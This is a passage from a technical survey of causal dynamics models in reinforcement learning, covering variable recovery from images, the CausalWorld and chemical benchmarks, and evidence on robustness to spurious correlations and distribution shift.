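SPARTAN comes closest to working from images, but in its two simulated environments the simulator marked which pixels belonged to each object. The features computed from those pixels may mix an object's position with its speed or colour. This does not affect SPARTAN's graph, because the graph's links run between whole objects. Features that mixed two objects would affect the graph, but the simulator's masks largely prevented this.

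Pitis and colleagues argue that any game or simulation written in a high-level programming language naturally divides into objects, because the program already stores them separately. This makes simulators convenient for this research but unrepresentative of a robot with a camera.

Comparisons with dense models are fair in that the dense models usually received the same variables, but well-separated variables help a causal model more. A dense model can predict from u and v about as well as from x and y, while a causal model needs x and y to have any advantage. Experiments that start from a simulator's variables therefore show what causal models can gain when someone has already found well-separated variables.

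### Recovering variables from images

In *CausalVerse*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well existing methods solve this problem. They built a dataset of about 200,000 realistic simulated images and 140,000 videos, covering 24 scenes of people, physical processes, robots and traffic. They generated each scene from a known causal graph, so they could compare the learned variables with the true ones.

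They used two main scores. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each true variable with a different learned one, choosing the pairs that correlate best, and averages the strengths of those correlations. R² measures how much of the variation in the true variables a regression can predict from all the learned ones together. The example above shows why both are necessary. If x and y are uncorrelated and vary equally, learning u and v instead gives a perfect R² of 1 but an MCC of 0.71. An even mixture of four such variables can lower the MCC to 0.5 without losing any information.

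The table shows averages over three image scenes: a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and refracted light.

| Method | Main source of information | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | The true values | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | Differences between domains | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive Learning | Comparisons between examples | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | Several views of the same scene | 0.40 | 0.84 |
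| Mechanism Sparsity | A penalty on dependencies | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The supervised network's results show that the images contain the necessary information. Three of the other methods also captured most of it, but their low MCC suggests that they left the variables mixed. MCC also falls if a method recovers a variable on a distorted scale, which would not harm a causal graph. Results were worse on video, where five methods designed for sequences had MCCs of 0.17 to 0.25 and R² of 0.49 to 0.65 on two scenes, one showing falling objects and the other a robot.

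Chen and colleagues deliberately left the methods' assumptions unmet, so these scores do not show that the methods fail under the conditions they were designed for. Contrastive Learning and Multiview aim to recover only groups of variables. Sufficient Change needs at least 2n + 1 domains if n variables differ between them, so the four views in the data were enough for only one such variable. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of the spring scene with enough views, the method's MCC clearly improved. Incorrect domain labels harmed the method much more than too few domains did. With wrong labels in a set of indoor scenes, its R² fell to −6.8, far worse than always guessing the average.

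An agent's designer will rarely know whether such assumptions hold, so the poor scores are a reasonable warning about using these methods in practice. Images from real cameras may be even harder, since the simulated images contain no sensor noise.

### What the newer guarantees leave mixed

Several theoretical results from 2026 show that a model can recover an environment's state, but often only as a mixture of the true variables. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) gives conditions under which a model recovers the state and its response to actions up to an orthogonal transformation, meaning a rotation or reflection. Apart from a constant scale, the change from x and y to u and v is such a transformation, so a model can satisfy the guarantee and still have a graph with six links when the true graph has three. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) proves that a model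 can recover the task-relevant variables as a block, but each learned variable in the block may be a linear mixture of the true ones.

A state recovered only up to rotation is enough for some purposes. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* points out that a planner can use the rotated state without modification if the cost of a plan stays the same under rotation. Straight-line distance to a goal state is one such cost, so an agent that minimizes it would choose the same plan whether its variables were x and y or a rotated pair.

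An agent that needs a sparse graph would need the state variables recovered individually. *DSReg* (2026) makes a similar point about a controller that moves one object or a monitor that watches one factor, and presents a method for recovering the variables this way.

### Variables first, or variables and links together

Kori and Russo's framework, described earlier, recovers entities and attributes from images before it looks for causal links. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest that learned low-dimensional representations could supply variables that satisfy CDL's assumptions. Learning the variables first makes it clear which guarantee each step needs, but if that step mixes variables together, the causal search can't separate them.

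The alternative is to use the links to help choose the variables. If x and y are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, then u and v are too, so the distribution of states can't show which pair is right. But the dynamics have three links when described with x and y, and at least four with any other linear mixture of them. So a model that learns its variables and dynamics together, with a penalty on links, would favour x and y.

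Lei and colleagues propose testing this idea by training SPARTAN's sparse dynamics model jointly with the image encoder. Their earlier method, VCD, identified a changed variable when given mixtures of particles' coordinates. *CausalWAM* (2026) applies a related penalty to robots that learn from demonstrations. Because observations alone can't identify hidden causes without further assumptions, it assumes that each part of an action depends on only part of the state. This assumption concerns how the demonstrator's actions depend on the state, so the penalty does not directly test whether sparse dynamics reveal the right variables.

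Sparsity can also select the wrong variables. Take two physical objects, p and q, that pull on each other, with the agent pushing only p:

p′ = 0.7p + 0.2q + a

q′ = 0.2p + 0.7q

This graph has five links. The sum s = p + q and the difference d = p − q follow s′ = 0.9s + a and d′ = 0.5d + a, which give a graph with only four. A learner that penalizes links would therefore replace the two objects with their sum and difference. The new variables predict just as well, but if q later becomes heavier, both of their mechanisms change, rather than only q's as in the original graph.

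CausalVerse offers only weak evidence about sparsity. The sparsity-based method did worst on the images, but Chen and colleagues had not made the scenes' graphs sparse. On video, a method with a sparsity constraint had the highest MCC in both scenes, though never above 0.25.

Data from several environments could settle cases like that of p and q, if usually only one object changes at a time. But such methods may need a lot of variation. Under the requirement of 2n + 1 domains, for example, ten changing variables would take 21 domains.

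Separate actions are another possible source of information. Wang describes FLAM, a model that learns from video without action labels. It divides each image into a chosen number of factors and infers a separate action for each, on the assumption that different entities often act independently. It predicted more accurately than a model with one action for the whole scene, and changing one factor's inferred action left the other factors unaffected. But when a green and a red agent always took the same actions and the model had few factors, it merged the two agents into one.

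## CausalWorld and other test environments

A test of whether causal models work better when an environment changes depends on what the researchers change. In a simulator, they can alter one property, such as a block's mass, and keep everything else the same. CausalWorld, a robot simulator released in 2020, is built around this idea. Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues (2021) describe it in detail in *CausalWorld*.

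### The robot, the blocks and the variables

CausalWorld simulates the TriFinger, an open-source robot with three fingers, each with three joints, which a laboratory can build for about $5,000. In every task, the robot must fill a goal shape with blocks. Ahmed and colleagues supply eight families of goals. Three use one block, which the robot must push across the floor, lift to a certain height or carry over a barrier. The fourth is a stack of two blocks. The rest use a variable number of blocks and include towers, other stable structures and heaps of dropped blocks. In the hardest family, the robot sees only the bottom and top layers of the goal and must work out what could go between them.

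All the tasks use the same score, the fraction of the goal shape that the blocks fill. The agent can receive images from three cameras, along with three images of the goal. It can instead receive a list of numbers that includes the robot's joint angles and each block's position, orientation, size and velocity.

An experimenter can intervene on almost any property of the simulation, either between episodes or during one. Each property has a range A, meant for training, and a range B, meant for testing. These are some of them, in the simulator's units:

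| Property | Range A | Range B |
|---|---|---|
| Block mass | 0.015 to 0.045 | 0.045 to 0.1 |
| Block size | 0.055 to 0.075 | 0.075 to 0.095 |
| Floor friction | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Downward gravity | 7 to 10 | 4 to 7 |
| Red, green and blue in each colour | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Goal height when lifting | 0.08 to 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.25 |

The two ranges meet but do not overlap, so a test in range B requires the agent to extrapolate, for example to heavier blocks than it has ever pushed. The experimenter can move all the properties to range B or only one, which helps identify the change an agent cannot handle. According to the *Evaluation Protocols* page of CausalWorld's documentation, the episodes in a test of mass are counterfactual versions of one another that differ only in the mass of one object.

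### The baseline experiments

Ahmed and colleagues trained agents on the three single-block families and the stack of two. They used PPO, SAC and TD3, three standard algorithms that learn a policy without a dynamics model. Each agent followed one of three training curricula:

- Every episode starts the same way, with the same goal.
- The goal's position and orientation vary within range A.
- All the properties vary within range A.

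Five runs of each combination gave 180 agents. All received a hand-designed reward for progress, because none succeeded when rewarded only for the share of the goal filled. PPO agents trained for up to 100 million time steps, and agents using the other two algorithms trained for 10 million.

With enough experience, agents learned all three single-block tasks, but none learned to stack two blocks. Their stacking scores stayed below 0.5, which suggests that they only pushed the lower block into place. Agents rarely learned anything when all the properties varied, even after 100 million steps.

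The researchers then ran each pushing agent through 12 evaluation protocols, with 200 episodes in each. The protocols vary different properties and keep the others at their defaults:

| What varies | In range A | In range B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the default task) | – | – |
| Block mass | Yes | Yes |
| Block size | Yes | No |
| Block's starting pose | Yes | No |
| Goal pose | Yes | No |
| Both poses | No | Yes |
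| Both poses and block mass | Yes | Yes |
| Both poses, block mass and floor friction | No | Yes |
| Everything | Yes | Yes |

Agents that had always trained on the same episode coped well with new starting poses for the block but did badly when the goal moved. Ahmed and colleagues think the agents could handle new starting poses because they had pushed the block all over the arena while learning. Agents that had trained with varied goals handled new goals well, but the test drew those goals from range A, the same range as in training, so the result shows only that the agents could interpolate within that range.

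Agents trained with everything varying failed throughout because they had never learned to push. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that these agents may have needed more data, or that no single strategy works for all the values when the agent can't observe them.

Mass is the only property that these protocols move into range B by itself. If an agent fails when both poses are in range B, the result does not show whether the block's pose or the goal's pose caused the failure. Users can define the missing single-property tests in the simulator.

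### Transfer without a graph

CausalWorld measures whether an agent can still do its task after an intervention, and an agent can do this without a causal graph. The agents that handled new goals had no dynamics model. An agent could also know every causal link and still lack the motor control to stack two blocks.

Ahmed and colleagues hoped that CausalWorld would also help researchers test causal discovery. They show part of the graph they expect a method to find, in which a block's next position depends on its mass, its current position, and the positions and torques of the fingers. But the standard protocols score only the filled volume and do not compare a learned graph with a true one.

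The standard changes are also a poor test of a mask, which protects a model against unfamiliar values of variables that are not parents. The numerical observations leave out colour, so changing it cannot mislead a dense or causal model that uses them. They also leave out mass, friction and gravity, which do affect how a block moves. For a causal dynamics model, a heavier block would be a changed mechanism, and the model would need something like AdaRL's change factor, not just a mask, to adapt.

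CausalWorld's standard curricula do not test spurious correlations, but an experimenter could do so by making colour correlate with mass, for example, and then breaking the correlation.

### Who has used it since 2024

The CDL, FCDL and SPARTAN papers all test their methods in environments other than CausalWorld. Recent users of CausalWorld have mostly studied transfer between tasks or learning from images.

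Wang and Jin (2024), in *Exploring CausalWorld*, studied how an agent that pushes blocks can reuse what it learned on easier tasks. They write that, to their knowledge, no earlier work had used CausalWorld mainly to explore transfer and curriculum learning, although transfer is one of the benchmark's stated purposes. They tried to train from images with several kinds of image network, but every attempt failed, so they used the numerical observations instead. They attribute the failure to the small size of the fingers in the images, which makes joint positions hard to tell apart.

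Learning from images has worked in a simpler task, in which only one finger moves and has to touch a target object before any of the others. Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, used this task to test ObjectZero, an agent that divides each image into objects and predicts how they interact. ObjectZero did about as well as EfficientZero V2, which has no separate representation of objects, and learned faster than the other methods they compared. ObjectZero links every object to every other, so the result is not evidence for or against sparse graphs. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar reaching task with a three-fingered robot and cubes of different colours and sizes.

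*Do-JEPA* (2026) comes closest to the question of spurious correlation. It uses CausalWorld's pushing task to create pairs of short recordings that start from the same state and have the same commands except for the first, which is mirrored. A pair is "responsive" if the block's displacement differs by at least 2 mm between the two recordings, and "non-responsive" if it differs by at most 0.5 mm. The dataset leaves out pairs in between.

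In the 6,000 training examples, a visual feature of the scene has a correlation of about 0.9 with the size of the effect. Three test sets then change this relationship, the physics or both:

| Test set | Visual feature | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | Correlation reversed | Same mass range as in training |
| Mechanism | No correlation | Heavier |
| Combined | Correlation reversed | Heavier |

The paper points out that the mechanism test changes two things at once. A model that does worse there may have relied on the visual feature or may have failed to adapt to the heavier blocks. A set with heavier blocks and the original correlation would help separate these explanations.

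Other work on causal reinforcement learning uses general robotics benchmarks. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, for example, reports results on 17 tasks from Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm tasks such as hammering a nail. Ahmed and colleagues object that nobody knows how much causal structure such hand-designed tasks share. Opening a door and opening a drawer may have a lot in common or very little, so successful transfer between them is hard to interpret.

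### An environment with a chosen graph

To check whether a method has learned the right graph, researchers need an environment whose graph they know. Ke, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide such an environment with a chemical theme. It contains several objects, usually five, each in one of five colours. The experimenter specifies the graph between the objects or generates it at random. When the agent recolours an object, all its descendants in the graph also change, each to a colour drawn at random with probabilities that depend on its parents' colours.

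The experimenter can separately vary the number of objects, the number of colours, the shape of the graph and the amount of randomness. CDL, GRADER, FCDL and ECL use versions of this environment. They learn from variables they are given, such as colours, whereas Ke and colleagues gave their models images.

They also built the grid world mentioned earlier, in which heavier blocks push lighter ones. In one version, darker blocks are heavier, so a model that has learned this rule should be able to handle shades it has never seen.

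Ke and colleagues compared four models. Two of them, an autoencoder and a variational autoencoder, are monolithic, meaning that they summarise the whole image in one list of numbers. The other two represent each object separately. A graph network combines the effects of pairs of objects, while a modular model has a separate network for each object, which can use information from all the others. Neither of these two has a mask that removes inputs, so both are dense in this respect. The comparison therefore tests the value of representing objects separately more than that of a sparse causal graph.

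### What the models learned from images

The main prediction score is how often the predicted next state is closer to the true one than to any other state in a large collection. These are the results in the chemical environment, in percent:

| Graph | Steps ahead | Modular | Autoencoder | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider | 1 | 20.9 | 21.0 | 8.4 |
| Chain | 1 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 3.6 |
| Chain | 5 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
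| Full | 1 | 16.0 | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| Full | 5 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 0.2 |

Ke and colleagues conclude that modular models did best on almost all the graphs. For prediction, this is true only several steps ahead, where their lead is small. One step ahead, the autoencoder did as well as the modular models or better. On the chain graph, the variational autoencoder did worse than both at one and five steps, but slightly better than both at ten. The variational autoencoder's published scores for the full and collider graphs are identical to the last digit, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

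The graph network did worst in every row of the table. Ke and colleagues attribute this to its restriction to pairs of objects, but the training method may matter more. In the block-pushing world with three blocks, the graph network scored 65% for predictions one step ahead when trained by reconstructing images, and 94% with contrastive training, which teaches a model to tell the true next state from other states. The chemical results in the table come from models trained by reconstruction.

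The models differed more when an agent used them to plan. Ke and colleagues report that the modular model gave the best planning results in almost every chemical setting. In a five-block version of the block-pushing world, where both shape and colour indicated weight, the agent had to reach arrangements ten random moves away. With contrastively trained models, it succeeded 68% of the time using the graph network, 63% using the modular model and 3% using the autoencoder.

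Accurate prediction did not guarantee good planning. In a test with five blocks whose shade showed their weight, the modular model identified the correct next state 99.7% of the time. But an agent using it to reach arrangements one move away succeeded only 28% of the time, compared with 22% for random actions.

In an early version of the chemical environment, a model could get a high prediction score without learning the causal graph. Ke and colleagues placed the objects at random in each episode, so almost every episode had a unique arrangement. A model could therefore identify the right state from the objects' positions and ignore their colours. Scores fell sharply once the positions were the same in every episode. CDL and GRADER avoid this problem by comparing the learned links directly with the true ones.

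Ke and colleagues also tested the block-pushing models on new shades. These are the prediction scores ten steps ahead with contrastive training, in percent:

| Model | 3 blocks, familiar shades | 3 blocks, new shades | 5 blocks, familiar shades | 5 blocks, new shades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 90.6 | 45.8 | 52.4 | 55.6 |
| Graph network | 72.1 | 44.5 | 50.1 | 55.3 |
| Autoencoder | 34.4 | 18.9 | 44.7 | 34.6 |

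The models with separate objects scored higher on new shades in both cases. But with three blocks, the modular model lost about half its accuracy, a slightly larger share than the autoencoder lost. With five blocks, only the autoencoder got worse, but its results varied so much between runs that the drop may be due to chance.

### Environments for local graphs and real traffic

The original chemical environment has one graph for all states. FCDL's version has two contexts with different graphs. So does FCDL's Magnetic environment, where a box attracts a ball only if both are red. CDL's robot-arm tasks run in the robot simulator robosuite. They include contacts that occur only in some states, but CDL compares its results with a single global graph.

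The simulators for Spriteworld, Interventional Pong and CREATE also report which objects interact.

The Waymo traffic recordings used in SPARTAN are the only real data in this group, and their causal links come from human judgement. Two people could reasonably disagree about whether a driver slowed for the car ahead or for a junction.

### Newer benchmarks

The December 2025 survey by da Costa Cunha and colleagues introduced 11 environments, which cover four problems:

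- Three versions of cart-pole, with a standard, longer or heavier pole, add eight misleading features to the four real state variables. In training, these features indicate the best action, but in testing they are random noise.
- Two slot-machine problems, a grid world and a version of blackjack each have a hidden factor that changes between episodes and determines the best action.
- The three one-step problems described earlier, with recordings affected by a hidden factor, concern medical doses, prices and advertising.
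- One environment adds visual noise, such as changing colours, background patterns and camera shake.

Only the cart-pole versions directly test reliance on spurious state variables, and the survey does not use them to test graph learning. Its own method, CausalPPO, receives only the four real variables. A fairer test of a causal dynamics model would supply all 12 variables and check whether the model drops the eight spurious ones.

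*ACWM-Phys* (2026) tests models that predict video from actions. Its eight simulated environments include cubes, rope, cloth, sand, water and robot arms. Each environment has its own planned change, such as more cubes, a longer rope or a different water level. The scores measure errors in the predicted images, and one counts only the pixels that change, so that a model can't score well just by reproducing a still background. None measures whether the model has learned which objects affect each other.

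### How the environments compare

The table describes each environment as the studies above used it. CausalVerse is not included because it tests the recovery of variables from images.

| Environment | True graph known? | Links vary by state? | Images? | Real data? | Who chose the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalWorld | In part | Yes, through contact | Optional | No, but the robot exists | Benchmark designers or the user |
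| *Do-JEPA*'s pushing data | Only whether an action had an effect | Yes | Yes | No | The method's developers |
| Chemical | Yes | Only in FCDL's version | In the original | No | The experimenter |
| Block pushing | Yes, though denser than first described | Yes | Yes | No | Benchmark designers |
| Magnetic | Yes | Yes | No | No | The method's developers |
| CDL's robosuite tasks | Yes | Yes, but scored as one graph | No | No | The method's developers |
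| Spriteworld | Yes | Yes | No | No | No planned change in CoDA's test |
| Interventional Pong | Yes | Very little | Yes, with objects marked | No | The method's developers |
| CREATE | Yes | Yes | Yes, with objects marked | No | The method's developers |
| Waymo traffic | Human judgement | Yes | No | Yes | No planned change |
| The survey's 11 environments | Designers know the misleading or hidden factors | Not a focus | One of 11 | No | The method's developers |
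| *ACWM-Phys* | Not scored | Yes, through contact | Yes | No | Benchmark designers |

No environment in the table has both real data and a causal graph known for certain. A laboratory could come closer to this with a physical TriFinger by changing a block's mass or the floor's friction and measuring the effect, though it could not change gravity.

In many of these environments, the researchers who proposed a method also chose the change that tested it. They may have good reasons, since a method that ignores irrelevant variables needs a test in which irrelevant variables change. But the choice can also favour the method. For example, a mask that removes a clock will look useful if the test changes the clock, but not if it changes the stiffness of the door's hinges. CausalWorld's ranges reduce this risk somewhat because they predate most of the methods, but the original CDL, FCDL and SPARTAN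 papers don't report scores on them.

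## Evidence on robustness to spurious correlation and distribution shift

How well a causal dynamics model works in a new situation depends on what has changed. Irrelevant variables can take new values, relevant variables can take new values, or the mechanisms can change. Removing false links from the model protects it only against the first kind of change.

### What a mask can protect against

Suppose a causal dynamics model has the correct parents for variable j, and f is its predictor. Its average error is

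Σ q(parents) × p(s′ⱼ | parents) × loss(s′ⱼ, f(parents))

where the sum runs over all values of the parents and of s′ⱼ, and q is how often each combination of parent values occurs. No other variable appears in the formula. In the room with two doors and a clock, the changes have these effects on predictions for door A:

| What changes | Example | Effect on a correct causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant values | The clock shows a time the robot has never seen | None, since q and p stay the same |
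| Relevant values | Door A stands at an angle the robot has never seen | q changes, so the model has to extrapolate |
| Mechanisms | Door A's hinge rusts | p changes, so f is wrong until the model relearns it |

A variable can be relevant to one prediction and irrelevant to another. For example, door B's angle matters for predicting door B but not door A. A causal model can therefore also handle new combinations of familiar values, as in the MoCoDA experiment, where a robot had to sweep two boxes after recordings in which it swept only one.

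A dense model can fail when irrelevant variables take new values, either because it learned a spurious correlation or because it is still slightly sensitive to those variables. Many experiments test only the second cause.

### Moving irrelevant objects

The best-known result comes from Wang and colleagues (2022), who trained CDL and several dense models on the same data, then moved irrelevant objects to unseen positions and measured how accurately each model predicted the variables that the move should not affect. All the models were about equally accurate in familiar states. After the move, CDL's accuracy stayed nearly the same, while the dense models lost 60% to 90% of theirs in some environments. The results are averages over three training runs.

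In the chemical environment, the simulator draws each object's position from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. For the main test, Wang and colleagues raised this to 1,000, making the distribution 100,000 times as wide. If a dense network had a weight of 0.001 on an irrelevant position, that position would typically contribute about 0.00001 to the calculation in training, too little for training to correct, but about 1 in the test.

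One dense model, a graph network, predicted about as well as CDL under smaller shifts. On the collider graph, this held when the positions were 10,000 times as spread out as in training, and on the chain and full graphs, when they were 1,000 times as spread out. The positions were independent of the colours the models had to predict, so the data contained no lasting correlation between them. The chemical test therefore measures sensitivity to unfamiliar inputs rather than reliance on spurious correlations.

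Clipping every input to its training range might have prevented much of the damage, because a dense model would then never have received a position of 1,000. Clipping is simple and needs no causal graph, though it also hides real changes in relevant variables. Wang and colleagues report no such baseline.

The robot-arm test is more realistic. It moved the irrelevant markers to positions with a standard deviation of 1, mostly outside the area where they had appeared in training. The graph network did much worse than CDL on this test. Trainable masks also did badly because they had learned a less accurate graph. One of the three CDL runs lost a little accuracy too, because of a false link from a marker.

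The size of the drop in this test is hard to interpret because the score is a log-likelihood, and Wang and colleagues limited each model's predicted standard deviation to at most 0.01. At 0.01, an error of 0.1 lowers the score by 50 units compared with a perfect prediction, whether or not the error would matter to a robot. Their test of complete policies is more informative. Over 100 episodes per policy, agents using CDL earned the most reward in unfamiliar states.

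Wang and colleagues also tested a sparse model called Neural Production Systems, which lets each variable depend on one other variable, chosen according to the current state. On the chemical collider graph, its accuracy fell from 88.0% to 35.7%, while CDL's stayed at 97.3%. The unfamiliar positions may have made the model choose the wrong parent. This can happen with a local graph, but not with a fixed mask, because the network that selects the local graph also receives the irrelevant variables.

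### When the true global graph hardly helps

Hwang and colleagues tested FCDL, which learns a local graph for each group of states, on a shift that a global graph cannot handle. They used the "full-fork" chemical environment, where the links between the other objects are inactive when the first object is red. In the test, the first object was always red, and the agent received noisy observations of two, four or six other objects and had to match the colours of the rest.

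In the test on Magnetic, the ball or the box was black, so the box did not attract the ball, and the box stood in an unseen place. These are the average rewards over eight runs, along with each model's accuracy in predicting the colours of the clean objects:

| Model | Chemical, training | Chemical, 2 noisy objects | Accuracy, 2 noisy objects | Magnetic, training | Magnetic, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
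| Dense network | 19.0 | 6.5 | 31% | 8.4 | 0.9 |
| CDL | 19.0 | 9.4 | 36% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| True global graph | 19.6 | 7.8 | 34% | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| NCD | 19.3 | 11.0 | 42% | 8.5 | 1.3 |
| FCDL | 19.3 | 15.3 | 66% | 8.5 | 4.8 |

The model with the true global graph did hardly better than the dense network. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 20%, so both had lost most of their ability to predict. The noisy objects are parents in the global graph because they matter whenever the first object is not red, so a correct global mask treats them as relevant and keeps their noise in the input. Only a model that could detect that these links were inactive could exclude them.

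With two noisy objects, CDL earned more reward than the true graph, perhaps because it had missed some links and so was exposed to less noise. With four or six, they earned about the same. So a more accurate graph is not necessarily more useful under a particular shift.

FCDL's advantage is large, but its accuracy still fell from 89% in familiar states to 66% with two noisy objects, 58% with four and 49% with six. With a perfect local graph, the noise would have had no effect in any of these cases. FCDL may have assigned some states to the wrong group, or learned imperfect graphs for the groups. Results also varied widely between runs. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points for accuracy with two noisy objects, and 3.0 for reward on Magnetic, where the average reward was only 4.8.

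The chemical rewards somewhat overstate or understate the losses, because the training task scored all ten objects and the test scored only the clean ones. Comparing the methods with one another is safer than comparing the two columns.

### Removing irrelevant objects

Lei and colleagues tested SPARTAN, the transformer with learned gates, by deleting objects instead of changing their values. For each object whose movement the model predicted, they removed all objects except its true parents and measured the percentage change in prediction error. The error should not change if the model uses only the parents.

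SPARTAN's predictions changed much less than an ordinary transformer's. In Interventional Pong, where the causal links hardly vary over time, a model with a single global graph was also robust. In CREATE, where the links change as balls hit objects, the global graph model did worse and SPARTAN did best. This fits the results for FCDL, since a fixed graph works well only if the same links stay active.

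The traffic test, on recordings from Waymo, includes a rare comparison with data augmentation. In an earlier study of the same data, a range of models without causal graphs had changes of 25% to 38%. Training with an augmentation scheme designed to improve robustness reduced the change to 22%, and SPARTAN's change was lower than that. A comparison across papers is weaker than a direct one, but it suggests that learned gates can add something that this kind of augmentation does not. Human labellers judged which vehicles to remove, so some of the removed vehicles may have mattered.

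The measure counts improvement as instability, because an error that halves scores the same as one that rises by half. It also penalises accurate models, since an increase of 1 is a 100% change for a model whose error was 1 but a 10% change for one whose error was 10. This second problem matters less when comparing SPARTAN with the ordinary transformer, because their normal errors were similar.

Deleting an object can also change the predictions of a model that does not rely on that object. Attention weights sum to one, so removing one object raises the others' weights. SPARTAN's published formula still includes objects whose gates are closed in the sum that normalizes the weights. If the code follows the formula, a deletion could slightly change SPARTAN's predictions even with perfect gates.

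### Robust models and robust policies

A dynamics model can ignore a variable while the agent's policy still relies on it. Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks (2025), in *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization*, describe an agent that pulls a lever to open a door. A light comes on when the door is open, but the reward depends only on the door. In their numerical version, X is the door's state, Z is the light's state, and the reward is 0.1 − 0.1X² plus noise, so the best possible total over 200 steps is about 20.

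They compared their method, C-MBPO, with MBPO, which uses a dense model, and with SAC, which has no dynamics model. C-MBPO learns a causal graph of the dynamics and the reward, then trains its policy on simulated experience. The tests first fixed the light at zero, then reversed it so that Z followed −X:

| Condition | SAC | MBPO | C-MBPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 18.6 | 18.6 | 19.1 |
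| Light fixed at zero | 17.6 | 17.0 | 19.1 |

A broken light reduced the ordinary agents' reward by only 5% to 9%, but when the light was reversed and became misleading, SAC's reward fell to 9.6 and that of MBPO, which has a dense model, fell to just 1.3. Caron and colleagues explain that the error enters MBPO twice, through its policy and through the reward model that generates its training data.

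This is a real test of spurious correlation, unlike CDL's chemical test. But a correct dynamics model would not be enough to pass it. The light does follow the door, so simulated experience from a correct model contains the same correlation, and a policy that receives both variables could still learn to rely on the light. CDL's abstraction would not remove the light either, since the action affects it through the door. The agent must also determine that the light does not affect the reward and leave it out of the policy's inputs. Caron and colleagues say that a causal agent can safely ignore the light, but their published algorithm has no step that removes it.

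The experiment has only two state variables, and the researchers designed both shifts around the irrelevant one. The published intervals show variation across 100 test episodes, not across training runs.

### Comparisons that favour the causal agent

All these experiments supplied separate variables or objects in advance, and the researchers chose a shift that their method was designed to handle. This is especially clear in CDL's test, which changed only variables that the correct graph excludes and scored only variables that do not depend on them. A model with the correct graph therefore could not lose accuracy. The experiment shows that CDL learned a good enough graph and that dense models can fail, but not how often real changes are of this kind.

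In the experiments in the December 2025 survey by da Costa Cunha and colleagues, the causal agents often had information that the ordinary ones lacked:

| Problem | Information for the causal method | Comparison | Causal result | Comparison result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading features in cart-pole | Only the four real variables | Agent with all 12 variables | 347 to 500 | 14 to 23 |
| Hidden factor in each episode | The factor's true value as a training label | Agent that does not infer the factor | 98.7% | 74.7% |
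| Recordings with a hidden factor | A proxy for the factor | Agent without the proxy | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Visual noise in a driving game | Extra training with the noise | The same agent before this training | −13 | −43 |
| Explaining predictions | Sensitivities of a learned dynamics model | Random scores | Variance 0.013 | Variance 0.075 |

In the cart-pole study, the ordinary agent's score fell by about 95% or more when the eight misleading features became noise. The causal agent never received those features, so its score could not change. The survey reports this as a "gap reduction" of up to 100%, but it is evidence only for removing misleading features that someone has already identified. With a heavier pole, the causal agent also did worse in training, scoring 346 against 490.

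None of the other four studies tests a learned graph either. The "structural causal model" used to explain predictions is a dense model, because its network receives the whole state and action. In the driving game, the improvement is the change in an agent's score from before to after it trained on the new images, and a score of −13 is still very poor.

Experiments often use few training runs. If two methods were equally good, all three runs of the first would beat all three runs of the second by chance 5% of the time. With eight runs of each, the probability is below 0.01%. CDL's largest drops are too big to dismiss as chance, but smaller differences in the field often rest on three to five runs.

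A bigger problem is that the baseline is usually a dense network of similar size, trained on the same limited data. An engineer would also try stronger regularisation, input clipping, data augmentation and more varied data. Varying the irrelevant variables during training directly addresses spurious correlation.

But augmentation can require some of the same knowledge as a mask. A designer can safely replace the clock reading in a recording only if the reading does not affect anything else. Collecting more varied data avoids this assumption, because the environment itself determines what happens. In Xing and colleagues' robot experiments, more varied data greatly improved the policy without a causal graph.

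The survey recommends causal methods for changing conditions, but says that ordinary deep reinforcement learning with data augmentation may be more practical for very high-dimensional observations. It also describes the extra complexity of causal methods as hard to justify when training and deployment conditions are the same.

### Reruns and null results

Other groups have mostly rerun causal methods on new tests as baselines for their own methods. Hwang and colleagues' results for CDL are the closest to an independent check. CDL again beat the dense models in the chemical environment, but with two noisy objects its advantage was 9.4 to 6.5, much smaller than the original paper suggests. On Magnetic, its lead over them was within the variation between runs. The new shifts required local graphs, so these results do not contradict the original ones, but they show that an advantage on one shift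 may largely disappear on another.

Some experiments described earlier found little or no benefit. The grid world of heavy and light objects had no links to remove, and a model without a graph performed as well as the masked one on fully observed multi-agent demonstrations. BECAUSE's mask raised success by about the same proportion before and after conditions changed. A better score after a shift can therefore come from a better agent overall rather than greater robustness.

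Wang, Zhao and colleagues write in *DSAP* (2026) that existing causal methods often struggle when the goal object or the task changes considerably. In their main example, an agent learns to lift a cube and then has to lift a differently shaped object. If the state does not record shape, the new object seems to follow a changed mechanism, and a mask over the recorded variables does not help. They propose using a learned graph as a proxy for the hidden factors that affect both the state and the goal.

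### Robots and deployed systems

In the most relevant robot study, Murillo-González and colleagues (2025) compared CADY, a model that draws a new causal graph for each prediction, with PETS, an ensemble of dense networks. When they froze a sensor reading partway through a simulated task, CADY's performance fell by 1.6% less than PETS's on Cartpole and 6.1% less on Pusher. With random noise in the sensors, the differences were 1.2% and 13%.

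They also simulated a wheeled robot, the Jackal, on two outdoor missions with errors in its estimated position and direction. In the second mission it had to climb a steep slope. These are the success rates, in percent:

| Variance of the errors | Mission 1, CADY | Mission 1, PETS | Mission 2, CADY | Mission 2, PETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 45 | 68 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 68 | 65 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 75 | 28 | 0 |
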